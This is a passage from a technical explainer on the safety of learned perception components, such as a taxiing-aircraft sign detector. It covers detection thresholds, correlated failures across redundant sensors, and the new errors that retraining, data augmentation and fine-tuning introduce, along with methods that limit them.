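Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a threshold when signs are rare. If one image in 100 contains a sign, raising the original model's threshold to cut false alarms from 6.7% to 0.6% increases accuracy from about 93% to 99%, but it also increases the share of signs missed from 6.7% to 31%.

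Lowering the detection threshold can also create a hazard, since the vehicle behind may hit a car that brakes hard for nothing. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which uses a BMW system as an example, therefore sets a separate safety requirement for needless braking, as does the safety case for the SMIRK pedestrian detector. The developer must then meet two failure-rate targets, and a threshold that meets one may break the other. If no threshold meets both, the developer needs a better model or some way of catching errors in operation.

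Burton points out that false alarms are often easier to catch than misses. Post-processing can check a false detection and might reject it because, for example, the supposed pedestrian has moved impossibly fast. A miss leaves nothing to check, so catching it may require another source of information, such as radar. If the filter for false alarms is good, the designer can set a low detection threshold, which produces more false alarms but fewer misses.

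At the lowest threshold, the original model in the table misses 2.3% of signs and raises false alarms on 16% of sign-free images. A filter that caught 95% of those false alarms would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.8%. Reaching 0.8% by changing the threshold alone would raise the miss rate to about 28%. The filter will probably discard some real signs too, but if it removed 1% of correct detections, the miss rate would still be only 3.3%. This benefit depends on the filter catching 95% of false alarms, which the developer has to demonstrate for the false alarms that actually occur.

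Confirmation over time, as in the 6-of-12 rule for the taxiing aircraft, is a filter of this kind. It works well on scattered errors but badly on consecutive ones, as Burton also notes. It also adds delay, and at full taxiing speed, waiting for one more image uses up about 1.5 metres of the distance available for stopping.

Designers can instead feed several past frames into the network and let it learn how to combine them. When Li and colleagues went from four frames to eight, the overall detection score rose from 75.7 to 76.4, but the score for cyclists fell from 76.5 to 76.1. The drop could be chance, but a developer who looked only at the overall score would miss it.

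### A second channel

Radar can detect some objects that a camera misses. If each sensor misses one object in 1,000 and either can trigger the response, multiplying the two probabilities gives one miss in a million, but this is valid only if the sensors fail independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) set a target probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour for an accident caused by a sensing mistake or other system failure. Checking this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. To avoid that, the paper assumed that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors.

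Gottschalk and colleagues show what happens when the assumption is slightly wrong. If each channel misses with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

The table applies this to two channels that each miss 1,000 objects per million.

| Correlation | Objects per million that both miss | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
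| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.25 | 251 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 600 | 1.7 times |

If the correlation between channels is ρ, the improvement can't exceed 1/ρ however accurate the channels become, so a correlation of 0.01 limits it to a factor of 100. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, pairs of networks that looked at the same images had correlations between 0.57 and 0.74, even when they differed in training data and architecture. Networks that each saw a digit from a different angle had correlations of about 0.25. These were small networks on simple images, so the figures don't apply directly to cameras and radar, but they don't support assuming a correlation near zero. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

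Two channels' failures are correlated if both channels get worse in the same conditions, even if neither influences the other. Suppose each misses one sign in 1,000 in clear air and one in ten in fog, that 5% of signs are in fog, and that the misses are independent within each condition. Both channels then miss about 500 signs per million, almost all of them in fog, so making both perfect in clear air would barely reduce that figure. Squaring each channel's average miss rate of about 0.6% would underestimate it at 35 per million.

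Different sensors can share weaknesses. In fault-injection experiments, *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and that safety violations rose significantly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that frozen frames and delays can corrupt sensor data before the system combines it. A second sensor also adds its own errors. In the 2025 experiments, a misaligned camera rarely caused a violation, but a misaligned lidar was among the most dangerous faults because the software couldn't resolve the resulting inconsistencies.

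The way a system combines its sensors determines which errors become less frequent. Suppose three independent sensors each miss 1% of obstacles and each report an obstacle 1% of the time when there is none. If any one sensor can trigger braking, the miss rate falls to one in a million, but the false alarm rate rises to almost 3%. If two of the three must agree, both rates fall to about 3 in 10,000.

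*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses two-of-three voting over radar, camera and lidar. In its example, a car in a traffic jam meets a vehicle partly blocking its lane once every 50 hours, and one collision in ten is fatal. To keep fatal collisions to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the system may fail in at most one of every two million such encounters. If the sensors failed independently, each could miss about one such vehicle in 2,450. But if the correlation between each pair were only 0.01, the system would fail at least eight times as often as allowed. To reduce common failures, the framework trains each channel on separate data. It also estimates the remaining risk by simulation, including the effects of shared conditions such as weather.

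### Refusing inputs

A system can also withhold its output when conditions are outside its operational design domain or an input looks unfamiliar. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to build this into an aircraft. In one, a simple monitor disconnects the learned component or marks its output as invalid. The monitor might have assurance level A and the learned component only level C. This assumes that losing the function matters less than getting a wrong answer. In the other, a backup takes over, which keeps the function available but requires the learned component to detect its own failure. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that such components can do this.

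Refusal improves safety only if what happens next is safer than carrying on. A car that detects heavy rain can slow down, hand control to the driver or come to a controlled stop. Each option has its own risk, but that risk may well be smaller than the risk of driving on with poor perception.

The taxiing alert is different because the pilots are in control whether or not it works. Suppose it misses 1.2% of signs in fog, like the new version in the earlier example. Switching it off would remove the crew's warnings about the other 98.8%. That would be safer only if the crew became much more careful once they knew the alert was off. Even if they overlooked every sign the alert missed, that would be only 1.2% of signs, so they would have to overlook fewer than that without it.

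Suppose 5% of signs are in fog, and the component misses 1.2% of those and 0.1% of signs in clear air. A monitor that correctly refuses 90% of the foggy signs and wrongly refuses 2% of the clear ones lowers the miss rate from 15.5 per 10,000 signs to about 10.6 per 10,000 accepted signs. It also makes the component unavailable for 6.4% of signs, about 30% of which are in clear air.

The developer can also exclude difficult conditions from the operational design domain. Burton expects that many applications will need such restrictions before anyone can make a convincing safety argument. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that restricting the domain can make the target stricter. If the target is to be safer than human drivers, and humans crash less often in the conditions that remain, the system has to beat a lower crash rate.

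## How retraining creates new errors, and how to limit them

Making a network more accurate usually means training it again, with more data, a larger architecture or different settings. The retrained network corrects some of the old one's errors and makes some that the old one didn't. A positive flip is an input that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right, and a negative flip is the reverse. Together they account for the whole change in the error rate:

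new error rate = old error rate − positive flip rate + negative flip rate

All four rates are shares of the same test inputs. In this invented example, an old sign detector misses 100 of 10,000 test signs, and its developer has two candidate updates.

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Old misses corrected (positive flips) | 30 | 90 |
| New misses (negative flips) | 10 | 70 |
| Misses remaining | 80 | 80 |
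| Share of remaining misses that are new | 13% | 88% |

Both updates cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.8%, so their accuracy is the same, and so is their failure rate if old and new misses are equally dangerous. But the developer knows much more about the old misses. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto et al., 2022) points out that engineers may have to examine failures individually and explain them to stakeholders, and that new errors force them to repeat this work even when total accuracy has improved. They would already have examined 70 of the 80 remaining misses after update A, but only 10 after update B. New errors also make it harder to use the old version's safety record as evidence for the new one.

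Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed two scores for comparing versions. The first is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps, which is 99.9% for update A and 99.3% for update B. The second is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, which is 88% for A and 13% for B. If a component is already accurate, the first score will be close to 100% for almost any update, so the second is more informative.

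For the taxiing aircraft, the developer should count flips per sign as well as per image. Under the 6-of-12 rule, a sign becomes a new miss if its missed images rise from six to seven, but not if they rise from zero to six. The developer should count false alarms separately, because an update can reduce new misses while adding new false alarms.

### Forgetting and regression

Researchers who update models on a stream of new data worry about forgetting, which is a fall in average accuracy on earlier data. A regression, in software engineering, is the failure of something that used to work. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that forgetting equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate if the previous version was the best so far on the earlier data. By this measure, neither update to the sign detector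 causes forgetting, since each corrects 20 more misses than it adds, but update B still regresses on 70 signs.

Ghiani and colleagues studied detectors of malicious Android apps, which need frequent updates because attackers keep changing their software. In one experiment, they updated a small neural network with three months of new apps at a time. Retraining on only the new apps gave a negative flip rate of 3.17% on malicious apps. Synaptic Intelligence, a standard method against forgetting, discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. It did not reduce regression in this experiment, with a negative flip rate of 3.40%.

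### Why equally accurate networks fail on different inputs

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, averaged over the training examples. Many different sets of weights give almost the same average loss but can get different inputs wrong. Random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, determine which set a training run reaches.

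*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate to measure the result. This is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test inputs. The paper compared two copies of ResNet-152, a standard image-recognition network, whose training differed only in the random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If exactly one network was right in each disagreement, each was right in half of them, because their accuracies are equal. Replacing one with the other would then produce negative flips on 5.2% of images, and about a quarter of the replacement's errors would be new. Both figures are lower if both networks were wrong in some disagreements.

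A large gain in accuracy can still introduce new errors. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152, the error rate fell substantially, but about 3% of images were negative flips, which AlexNet had classified correctly and ResNet-152 got wrong. ResNet-152 gets about 22% of images wrong, so roughly one in seven of its errors was new.

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) explains this with decision boundaries, the lines between inputs that a network assigns to different classes. Two networks can misclassify the same number of test points even when their boundaries lie in different places. They then classify every input between the two boundaries differently.

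The same thing happens with very simple models. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of logistic regression models, which have no hidden layers, to predict credit risk from 6,000 records. The models in each pair differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Both were about 70.5% accurate, but on average the second model was wrong on 5.5% of the cases the first got right, and about 22% of its errors were new. These two averages imply different negative flip rates, 3.9% and 6.4% of all test cases, so neither rate is precise.

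Across many pairs of models, the new errors all came from a pool of about 800 of the 1,973 test cases. These tended to be cases where the models had low confidence and had switched repeatedly between right and wrong answers during training. But Srivastava and colleagues also found some where one of the models had high confidence, so a monitor that checks only the network's confidence would miss some new errors.

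Training many times and keeping the network that scores best on a test set may do little to reduce errors on new inputs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The average run classified 94.42% of test images correctly, and the best runs exceeded 95%, which means over 10% fewer errors. After long training, however, runs that did well on one set of images had almost no advantage on another. A developer who kept the best run would have selected a network whose errors happened to fall outside the test set.

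Runs with similar accuracy can also differ in other properties that matter for safety. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no small disturbance will change the answer. Across ten seeds, the best and worst networks differed by 83 percentage points. In an earlier experiment with 50 seeds on ImageNet, accuracy varied by only half a percentage point.

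### When more data brings new errors

More training data usually raises accuracy, but it can also raise the negative flip rate. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) repeatedly added labelled images to the training data and retrained the model. Accuracy rose throughout. The negative flip rate fell when the images came from 5 or 20 categories and rose when they came from 50 or 100. It also rose when some categories were scarce in the training data but common in the test data. This is probably because each additional example can move the decision boundary a long way when the model has few examples of a category. Driving and taxiing data have the same problem because they contain many rare objects and conditions.

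Wrong labels can make the damage from retraining much worse. Srivastava and colleagues trained a character recogniser on 4,960 clean images, then retrained it on 24,800. In the larger set, they deliberately swapped some labels between the letters "i" and "l", and between the letter "o" and the digit "0", at a noise level of 25%. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit "0", from 77% to 17% on the lower-case "l", and from 79% to 21% on the capital "Z", whose labels they had not changed.

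Checking accuracy class by class would have caught these failures, but it can miss others. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, using data in which many reviews of comedies were mislabeled. At some noise levels, the update improved accuracy on both positive and negative reviews but reduced it on comedies. Counting negative flips can expose a problem like this without anyone guessing the affected group in advance.

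### Keeping the new model close to the old one

The most obvious remedy is to change the loss so that errors count more on training images the old model got right. Yan and colleagues found that this barely helped on ImageNet. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, it raised the negative flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1%.

Their own method, focal distillation, makes the new network imitate the old one's raw outputs. A network produces one score for each class and chooses the class with the highest. The training loss becomes:

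loss = classification loss + λ · Σ [α + β · r(x)] · ½ ‖new scores − old scores‖²

The sum runs over the training images, and λ sets the overall strength of the imitation. The term r(x) is 1 if the old model classified image x correctly and 0 otherwise. Each image therefore has weight α + β if the old model classified it correctly, and α if not. Setting β to zero gives ordinary distillation, which copies the old model's mistakes as strongly as its correct answers.

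Yan and colleagues tested the effect of different weights by training ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, twice on the same ImageNet data. The old network had an error rate of 30.24%. The positive flip rates below are calculated as the old error rate minus the new one, plus the negative flip rate.

| Training of the new network | Error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
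| No treatment | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Ordinary distillation (α = 1, β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| Only images the old model got right (α = 0, β = 1) | 31.52% | 5.25% | 3.97% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 20) | 33.55% | 6.94% | 3.63% |

With the best weights, focal distillation cut negative flips by almost two-thirds at nearly the same error rate, but it also cut positive flips by two-thirds. It prevented new errors on about 4.1% of images and left old errors uncorrected on about 4.3%. Imitating the old model only where it was right worked much less well, because the new network must be trained on the old one's behaviour on all images to reproduce it. Too large a β also did harm.

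The drawback is clearer when the update is meant to improve accuracy. In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50. Without focal distillation, the error rate fell to 25.85%, with 4.89% negative flips and 9.28% positive flips. With it, negative flips fell to 2.92% and positive flips to 6.63%, and the error rate was 26.53%. For every three new errors it avoided, focal distillation left about four old errors that the update would otherwise have corrected. If all errors do equal harm, this is a bad trade-off for a developer who needs to meet a failure-rate target. It makes sense only if new errors do more harm than old ones, or if the component already meets its target by a comfortable margin.

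Ghiani and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added focal distillation to their malware detectors. On one dataset, it cut the negative flip rate of Synaptic Intelligence on malicious apps from 2.92% to 1.75%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 85.0% to 81.2%. Correct verdicts on harmless apps became more stable. In a safety application, the same pattern would mean fewer new false alarms but more total misses, so the developer would have to check both.

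Developers can also minimise the loss under the constraint that the negative flip rate stays at zero or below a fixed limit. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), earlier work on language models began with such a limit but relaxed it into a distillation term for training. This term encourages the finished model to stay within the limit but does not guarantee it. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes another compromise, giving text classifiers weights partway between those of the old and new models.

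### Averaging several networks

Ensembles reduce negative flips even when the new model isn't trained to imitate the old one. Yan and colleagues built the old and new models as ensembles of 16 ResNet-18 networks each, averaging the scores within each ensemble. Negative flips fell to 1.70%, and the error rate fell to about 26%. As they added networks, the error rate soon stopped improving, while negative flips kept falling.

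Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) explain why in *ELODI*. For a given image, the scores from independently trained copies of a network scatter around a mean with covariance Σ. Averaging m copies reduces the covariance to Σ/m, so the difference between two such ensembles of the same design has mean zero and covariance 2Σ/m. With 16 copies in each ensemble, the typical difference is a quarter as large as between two single networks. Large differences therefore become rare, and with them the many negative flips they cause, including some on images far from the decision boundary. If the new ensemble uses a different architecture, the two means differ, and adding more copies can't remove the flips that this causes.

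As in the experiments with handwritten letters, errors common to all the networks remain, so part of the increased agreement between the old and new versions comes from both failing on the same images. A 16-network ensemble also needs 16 times as much computation to run as a single network, which an aircraft or car may not be able to provide.

Zhao and colleagues avoid most of that cost by training one network to imitate an ensemble. They train eight copies of the new design, average their scores, and use this loss for the network that will enter service:

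loss = (1 − a) · classification loss + a · Σ (network's score − ensemble's score)²

The sum covers only the ten classes with the highest scores, and the coefficient a balances the two terms. In an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the method had a negative flip rate of 2.11%, compared with 4.30% for ordinary training. The error rate also fell, from 24.66% to 23.10%. Positive flips stayed just under 10%, so the method corrected no fewer old errors.

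The extra work is in training, where each version needs eight additional networks. The result also depends on having trained the old network in the same way, which a developer can't do if that version is already in service. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues add a second term that pulls the new network towards the existing one, as in focal distillation.

### Adding new classes

Negative flips are especially common when an update teaches a network new categories, such as additional types of sign, because each new category is another wrong answer the network can give for an image from an old one. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a network on half of the ImageNet categories and its replacement on all of them. On the original categories, the error rate rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, and the negative flip rate was 9.15%.

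They attribute this to shrinking margins. An image's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and a small margin means that a slight shift can change the answer. To protect the old classes, they add a fixed bonus k to the scores of the new classes during training:

loss = −log [ exp(z_y + Δ_y) / Σ exp(z_i + Δ_i) ]

Here z_i is the score for class i, y is the correct class, and Δ_i is k for new classes and 0 for old ones. This bonus raises the new classes' scores during training, so the network has to learn larger margins for the old classes. The bonus is removed in use, but the larger margins remain. Because this alone makes the network poor at recognising the new classes, Ricci and colleagues add two focal distillation terms. One pulls the network towards the old model, and the other towards a separate model trained normally on all the classes.

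With one version of the method, the negative flip rate fell from 9.15% to 6.09%, and the error rate on the old classes fell from 28.4% to 24.7%. The overall error rate barely changed, at 32.8%. Since the test contains equal numbers of old and new classes, the error rate on the new classes, which the update was meant to add, must have risen from about 37% to 41%. That could be the wrong tradeoff if a new type of sign marks a serious hazard. The method also requires training the additional model and tuning k for each dataset.

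### Repairing individual weights

Ordinary retraining can change every weight in a network. Weight-level repair changes only a few, in the hope of correcting particular errors without disturbing anything else. Tokui and colleagues' tool, NeuRecover, chooses those weights from the history of training:

1. It compares the finished network with a copy saved one training pass earlier, and finds images that the network got right before and now gets wrong, as well as images that improved.
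2. It ranks weights by how much they changed between the two copies and how strongly they affect each group of images.
3. It selects weights that changed a lot and strongly affect the images that got worse, then removes any that strongly affect the images that improved.
4. It searches for better values using particle swarm optimisation. Many candidate sets of values move through the space of possibilities, each drawn towards the best set it has found and the best that any candidate has found.

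The search favours candidates that correct many errors and preserve many correct answers. Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover on three image collections, including one of German traffic signs. It often caused less than a quarter as many new errors as an earlier repair tool that chose weights using only misclassified images. When used to fix one specific type of failure, NeuRecover made under 2% of correct answers wrong, at most a quarter of the rate for retraining.

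Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2023), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to eliminate all new errors. Their trial at Fujitsu took place in autumn 2022, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception of Image Recognition* (2023). They used a network that sorted images of cars into seven classes, and divided 10,186 images into training, validation, repair and test sets. Nobody had kept the training history, so they used a simpler version of NeuRecover that selects weights affecting misclassified images but not correctly classified ones.

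Each candidate repair received a score:

score = share of target errors corrected + α · share of sampled correct answers kept + terms based on the loss

A larger α puts more weight on avoiding new errors. An optional rule set the score to zero if any sampled correct answer became wrong. Nakagawa and colleagues ran each of 66 combinations of settings ten times. Their three targets were partly hidden cars, front and rear views, and front and rear views that were rare in training but became common later.

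For partly hidden cars, the researchers kept overall accuracy from falling but couldn't avoid new errors on individual images. They suggest that this target was harder because objects can hide a car in many ways. For front and rear views, they found repairs with no new errors, but the gain in accuracy was small, and smaller still when those views had been rare in training. When they required no new errors in either the training or the test data, the repairs corrected very few images, sometimes one or none. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged.

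Raising α reduced both new errors and repairs. Sampling 1,000 correct images instead of 500 increased new errors, even though the search had more correct answers to protect. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that each new error then lowered the score by less. Every repair also counted equally towards the score, so the search favoured errors that were easy to correct or resembled many others. It gave no priority to rare and difficult cases, which may be the most dangerous.

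In another project described by the National Institute of Informatics, researchers addressed this weakness by weighting repairs according to risk. They worked with car companies to sort 12 types of recognition error into three risk levels, then combined repairs according to those levels. *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes models that predict how many errors a repair method will correct and how many it will introduce, so developers can estimate in advance whether a repair is worth trying.

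### Keeping the old version running

A system with enough computing power could keep both versions and use the old one's answer when the new one seems to have regressed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this with five updates to small language models. They sent the 10% of questions with the highest estimated risk back to the old model. Of the three cases they discuss in detail, only one showed a clear benefit, a gain of 1.8 percentage points on a programming test. No single warning sign worked best across all tasks and updates. Going back to the old model also loses the new one's corrections on those questions.

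More simply, a sign detector can issue an alert if either version confirms a sign. The system then misses a sign only when both versions miss it. With update A, it would miss 70 of the 10,000 signs. With update B, it would miss only 10, even though B makes far more new errors when used alone. The system would also raise every false alarm that either version raises.

### Why no new errors in testing doesn't mean none in use

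A repair that corrects even one error moves the decision boundary. Inputs that the boundary passes over get a different answer, and for some of them the old answer may have been right. A test with no negative flips shows only that no test image went from a right answer to a wrong one. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that preventing regression on unknown data is inherently difficult because developers can repair only known data.

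A small test can easily fail to reveal new misses caused by retraining. If new misses occur on a proportion q of signs, the chance of seeing none in n independent encounters is (1 − q)ⁿ. The taxiing system is allowed to miss 2 signs in 10,000. Even if new misses alone reached that limit, a test with 1,000 signs would show none of them about 82% of the time. The developer would need about 15,000 signs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even a large collection of images may contain too few separate signs, because many images can show the same sign.

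That calculation also assumes that the developer didn't use the test signs to choose the repair. Nakagawa and colleagues tried many settings and reported the results with the fewest new errors on the test data. Some of those repairs may have succeeded partly by luck, like the training runs that looked best on one test set and had no advantage on another. The researchers' strictest criterion covered only the group of images they were trying to repair, so a repair could meet it and still cause new errors on other images.

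A developer can keep a collection of signs that earlier versions failed to recognise and require every new version to recognise them all. This prevents known failures from returning unnoticed, but estimating how often a new version will fail requires fresh signs, in the proportions expected in service.

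## How errors move between operating conditions

A component's overall failure rate is an average over its operating conditions, weighted by how often each one occurs:

overall failure rate = Σ w_c · f_c, summed over all conditions c

Here w_c, which comes from the operational profile, is the share of demands that arise in condition c, and f_c is the probability that the component fails on one of those demands. An update changes the values of f_c, and the overall rate falls if the reductions outweigh the increases when each change is multiplied by its w_c. A condition with a tiny share can affect the total only if its failure rate rises very sharply, but this can easily happen in a component that combines several images.

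In a hypothetical example, the taxiing aircraft uses its 6-of-12 rule, and misses are independent within each condition. The old network misses the sign in 10% of images in every condition. The new network misses it in 5% of images on 99.9% of approaches, but on the other 0.1%, perhaps in dense fog at dusk, it misses the sign in 50% of images.

| Condition | Share of approaches | Images missed, old | Images missed, new | Signs missed per 100,000, old | Signs missed per 100,000, new |
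|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 10% | 5% | 5 | 0.05 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 5 | 38,700 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 10% | 5.05% | 5 | 39 |

The new network's average miss rate per image is almost half the old one's, yet the system now misses about eight times as many signs and exceeds its target of 20 missed signs per 100,000. Nearly all the missed signs come from the rare condition. The miss rate per image rose fivefold there, but the miss rate per sign rose about 7,700-fold, because missing at least seven of 12 images is very unlikely when the chance of missing each one is 10% and quite likely when it is 50%.

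The comparison also depends on the share of approaches in the rare condition, which the developer may not know well. The new network is safer than the old one if that share is below about 1 in 7,800, and it meets the target if the share is below about 1 in 1,900. At 12 images per approach, the 26,393 test images that Pai asks for would cover about 2,200 approaches, only about two of them in the rare condition.

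### Changing the mix of training data

Training minimises a similar sum, in which each condition's loss is weighted by its share of the training data. A developer who adds foggy images gives fog more weight in training, although fog is no more common in service. The network may then get better in fog and worse in clear air.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested this with a ground-based drone detector. They trained one copy on clear video and another on a mixture of clear and artificially fogged images. Both copies had the same architecture, starting weights and training schedule, so only the data differed. They then tested both in clear air and at ten levels of fog.

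The detectors' scores are mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, which combines misses and false alarms over a range of detection thresholds. Training with fog raised the score by up to 32 points in fog but reduced clear-sky accuracy by 9.1%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the site has fog. Neither the copy trained with fog nor the one trained without it worked in the thickest fog. The artificial fog was also densest in the middle of the image, where the camera operator had kept most of the drones, so the gain might differ in real fog.

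Most of the studies that follow use this score or a similar one. It can show which conditions improved and which got worse, but it isn't a miss rate at a fixed threshold, so an engineer can't put it into the weighted sum.

Other changes to the training mix move errors much less. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) trained a network to label every pixel of a road scene with a category such as road or pedestrian. The table gives the network's score out of 100 for how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones.

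| Training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, clear weather only | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| The same plus simple alterations, such as colour shifts and blurring | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| The same plus several kinds of synthetic bad weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Real, all conditions | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 |

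Simple alterations raised the night score by 2.8 points and lowered the fog and clear scores by 0.2 and 0.4. These losses are small enough to be chance, even though each result averages ten training runs. In this experiment, then, the network improved at night without a serious loss elsewhere. Real images from every condition worked best and improved every score.

Training a detector on synthetic bad weather doesn't always make it more accurate. *TTA-DAME* (2025) reports that altering a driving detector's training images to prepare it for fog and heavy rain made it worse overall. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used an image generator to add bad weather to training scenes. The Faster R-CNN detector improved by up to 7 points on pedestrians at night in rain, but YOLO detectors showed no clear gain. A developer therefore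 can't assume that a data mix that helped one architecture will help another.

### Augmentation that removes a cue

Augmentation relies on the original label still being correct for the altered image, which may hold for some categories but not others. A mirror image of a No Entry sign is still a No Entry sign, but mirroring turns a left arrow into a right arrow. If the developer mirrors every training image and keeps the labels, the network learns to confuse the two arrows.

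*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) measured this effect on ImageNet with random cropping, which trains the network on pieces of each image. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with increasingly severe cropping, until a piece could be as small as 8% of the original, and averaged 20 runs at each setting. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the category "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. A small piece of a gown may not show what distinguishes the gown from other clothing.

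They also prove a simple version of the argument. If augmentation changes an image's correct answer but the developer keeps the old label, any network that fits the augmented training data perfectly must get at least one image wrong.

The damage can carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a final layer to recognise the plants and animals in iNaturalist. Cropping during the original training cut accuracy on one iNaturalist category from 70% to 30%. Developers who build a sign detector from a general-purpose network could inherit a similar weakness from someone else's training choices.

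Lost cues can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay, which penalises large weights and doesn't change the images, also raised accuracy on some categories and lowered it on others. The architecture matters too. In a statistical test at the 95% level, cropping failed to improve 4.5% of categories for ResNet-50 but only 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) later found that much of the apparent damage came from the test labels. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects or could reasonably have more than one label, but the original test accepts only one. The team repeated the cropping experiment and scored it again with corrected labels that accept any reasonable answer. This reduced the average loss in the 50 worst-affected categories from 5 percentage points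 to 1. With the corrected labels, the most severe cropping gave the best result for "barn spider", the first example Balestriero and colleagues had given.

Some of the damage was real, because 37 categories still lost more than 4 points of accuracy with the corrected labels, though none lost more than 11. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute these losses to augmentation making some categories look alike. For example, a small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars.

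This explains why an earlier remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues tried to protect the harmed categories by cropping only the images of categories that benefited. Leaving the wheel images whole didn't help, because those images weren't the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the categories that the network was wrongly reporting more often, such as "car", and accuracy on the affected group rose by 2.5%. A developer who sees new misses on one type of sign should therefore check which category the network now reports instead.

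### Fine-tuning on one kind of weather

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on new data. If all the new data come from one condition, the loss doesn't penalize errors in the others. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025) fine-tuned a daytime object detector on night images from a simulated driving dataset. Its daytime score fell from 36.2 to 28.8. Its night score was 35.3, slightly better than that of a detector trained only on night images. They don't give the daytime detector's original night score, so the size of the gain is unclear.

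In a longer experiment with networks that label every pixel, the researchers fine-tuned one network on five conditions in turn. The table compares its final scores with those of five separate networks and of one network trained on all the data together.

| Condition, in training order | Separate network for each condition | One network, fine-tuned in turn | One network, trained on everything together |
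|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Clear night | 77.8 | 29.5 | 78.4 |
| Fog | 78.5 | 55.9 | 81.1 |
| Rain | 84.1 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| Overcast | 83.6 | 84.2 | 84.5 |

The fine-tuned network did well only in the condition it was trained on last. It scored worst at night, probably because the three later stages contained only daytime images. A developer who tested the final version only in overcast weather would have seen a slight improvement.

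Training one network on data from all the conditions avoided the problem and beat the separate networks in all five, but it requires the developer to have kept the old data and to do a full training run. Muralidhara and colleagues propose keeping the separate networks and choosing between them for each image. Each condition also has a small network trained to reconstruct images from that condition, and the system picks the condition whose small network reconstructs the new image best. This identified the right condition only 77% of the time, but the average score was 81.5, close to the 82.6 for joint training, because most mistakes were between similar conditions, where either network would work. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* applies a similar idea to large driving models that process both images and text, sending each scene to a specialised part of the system according to cues such as visibility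 and traffic density.

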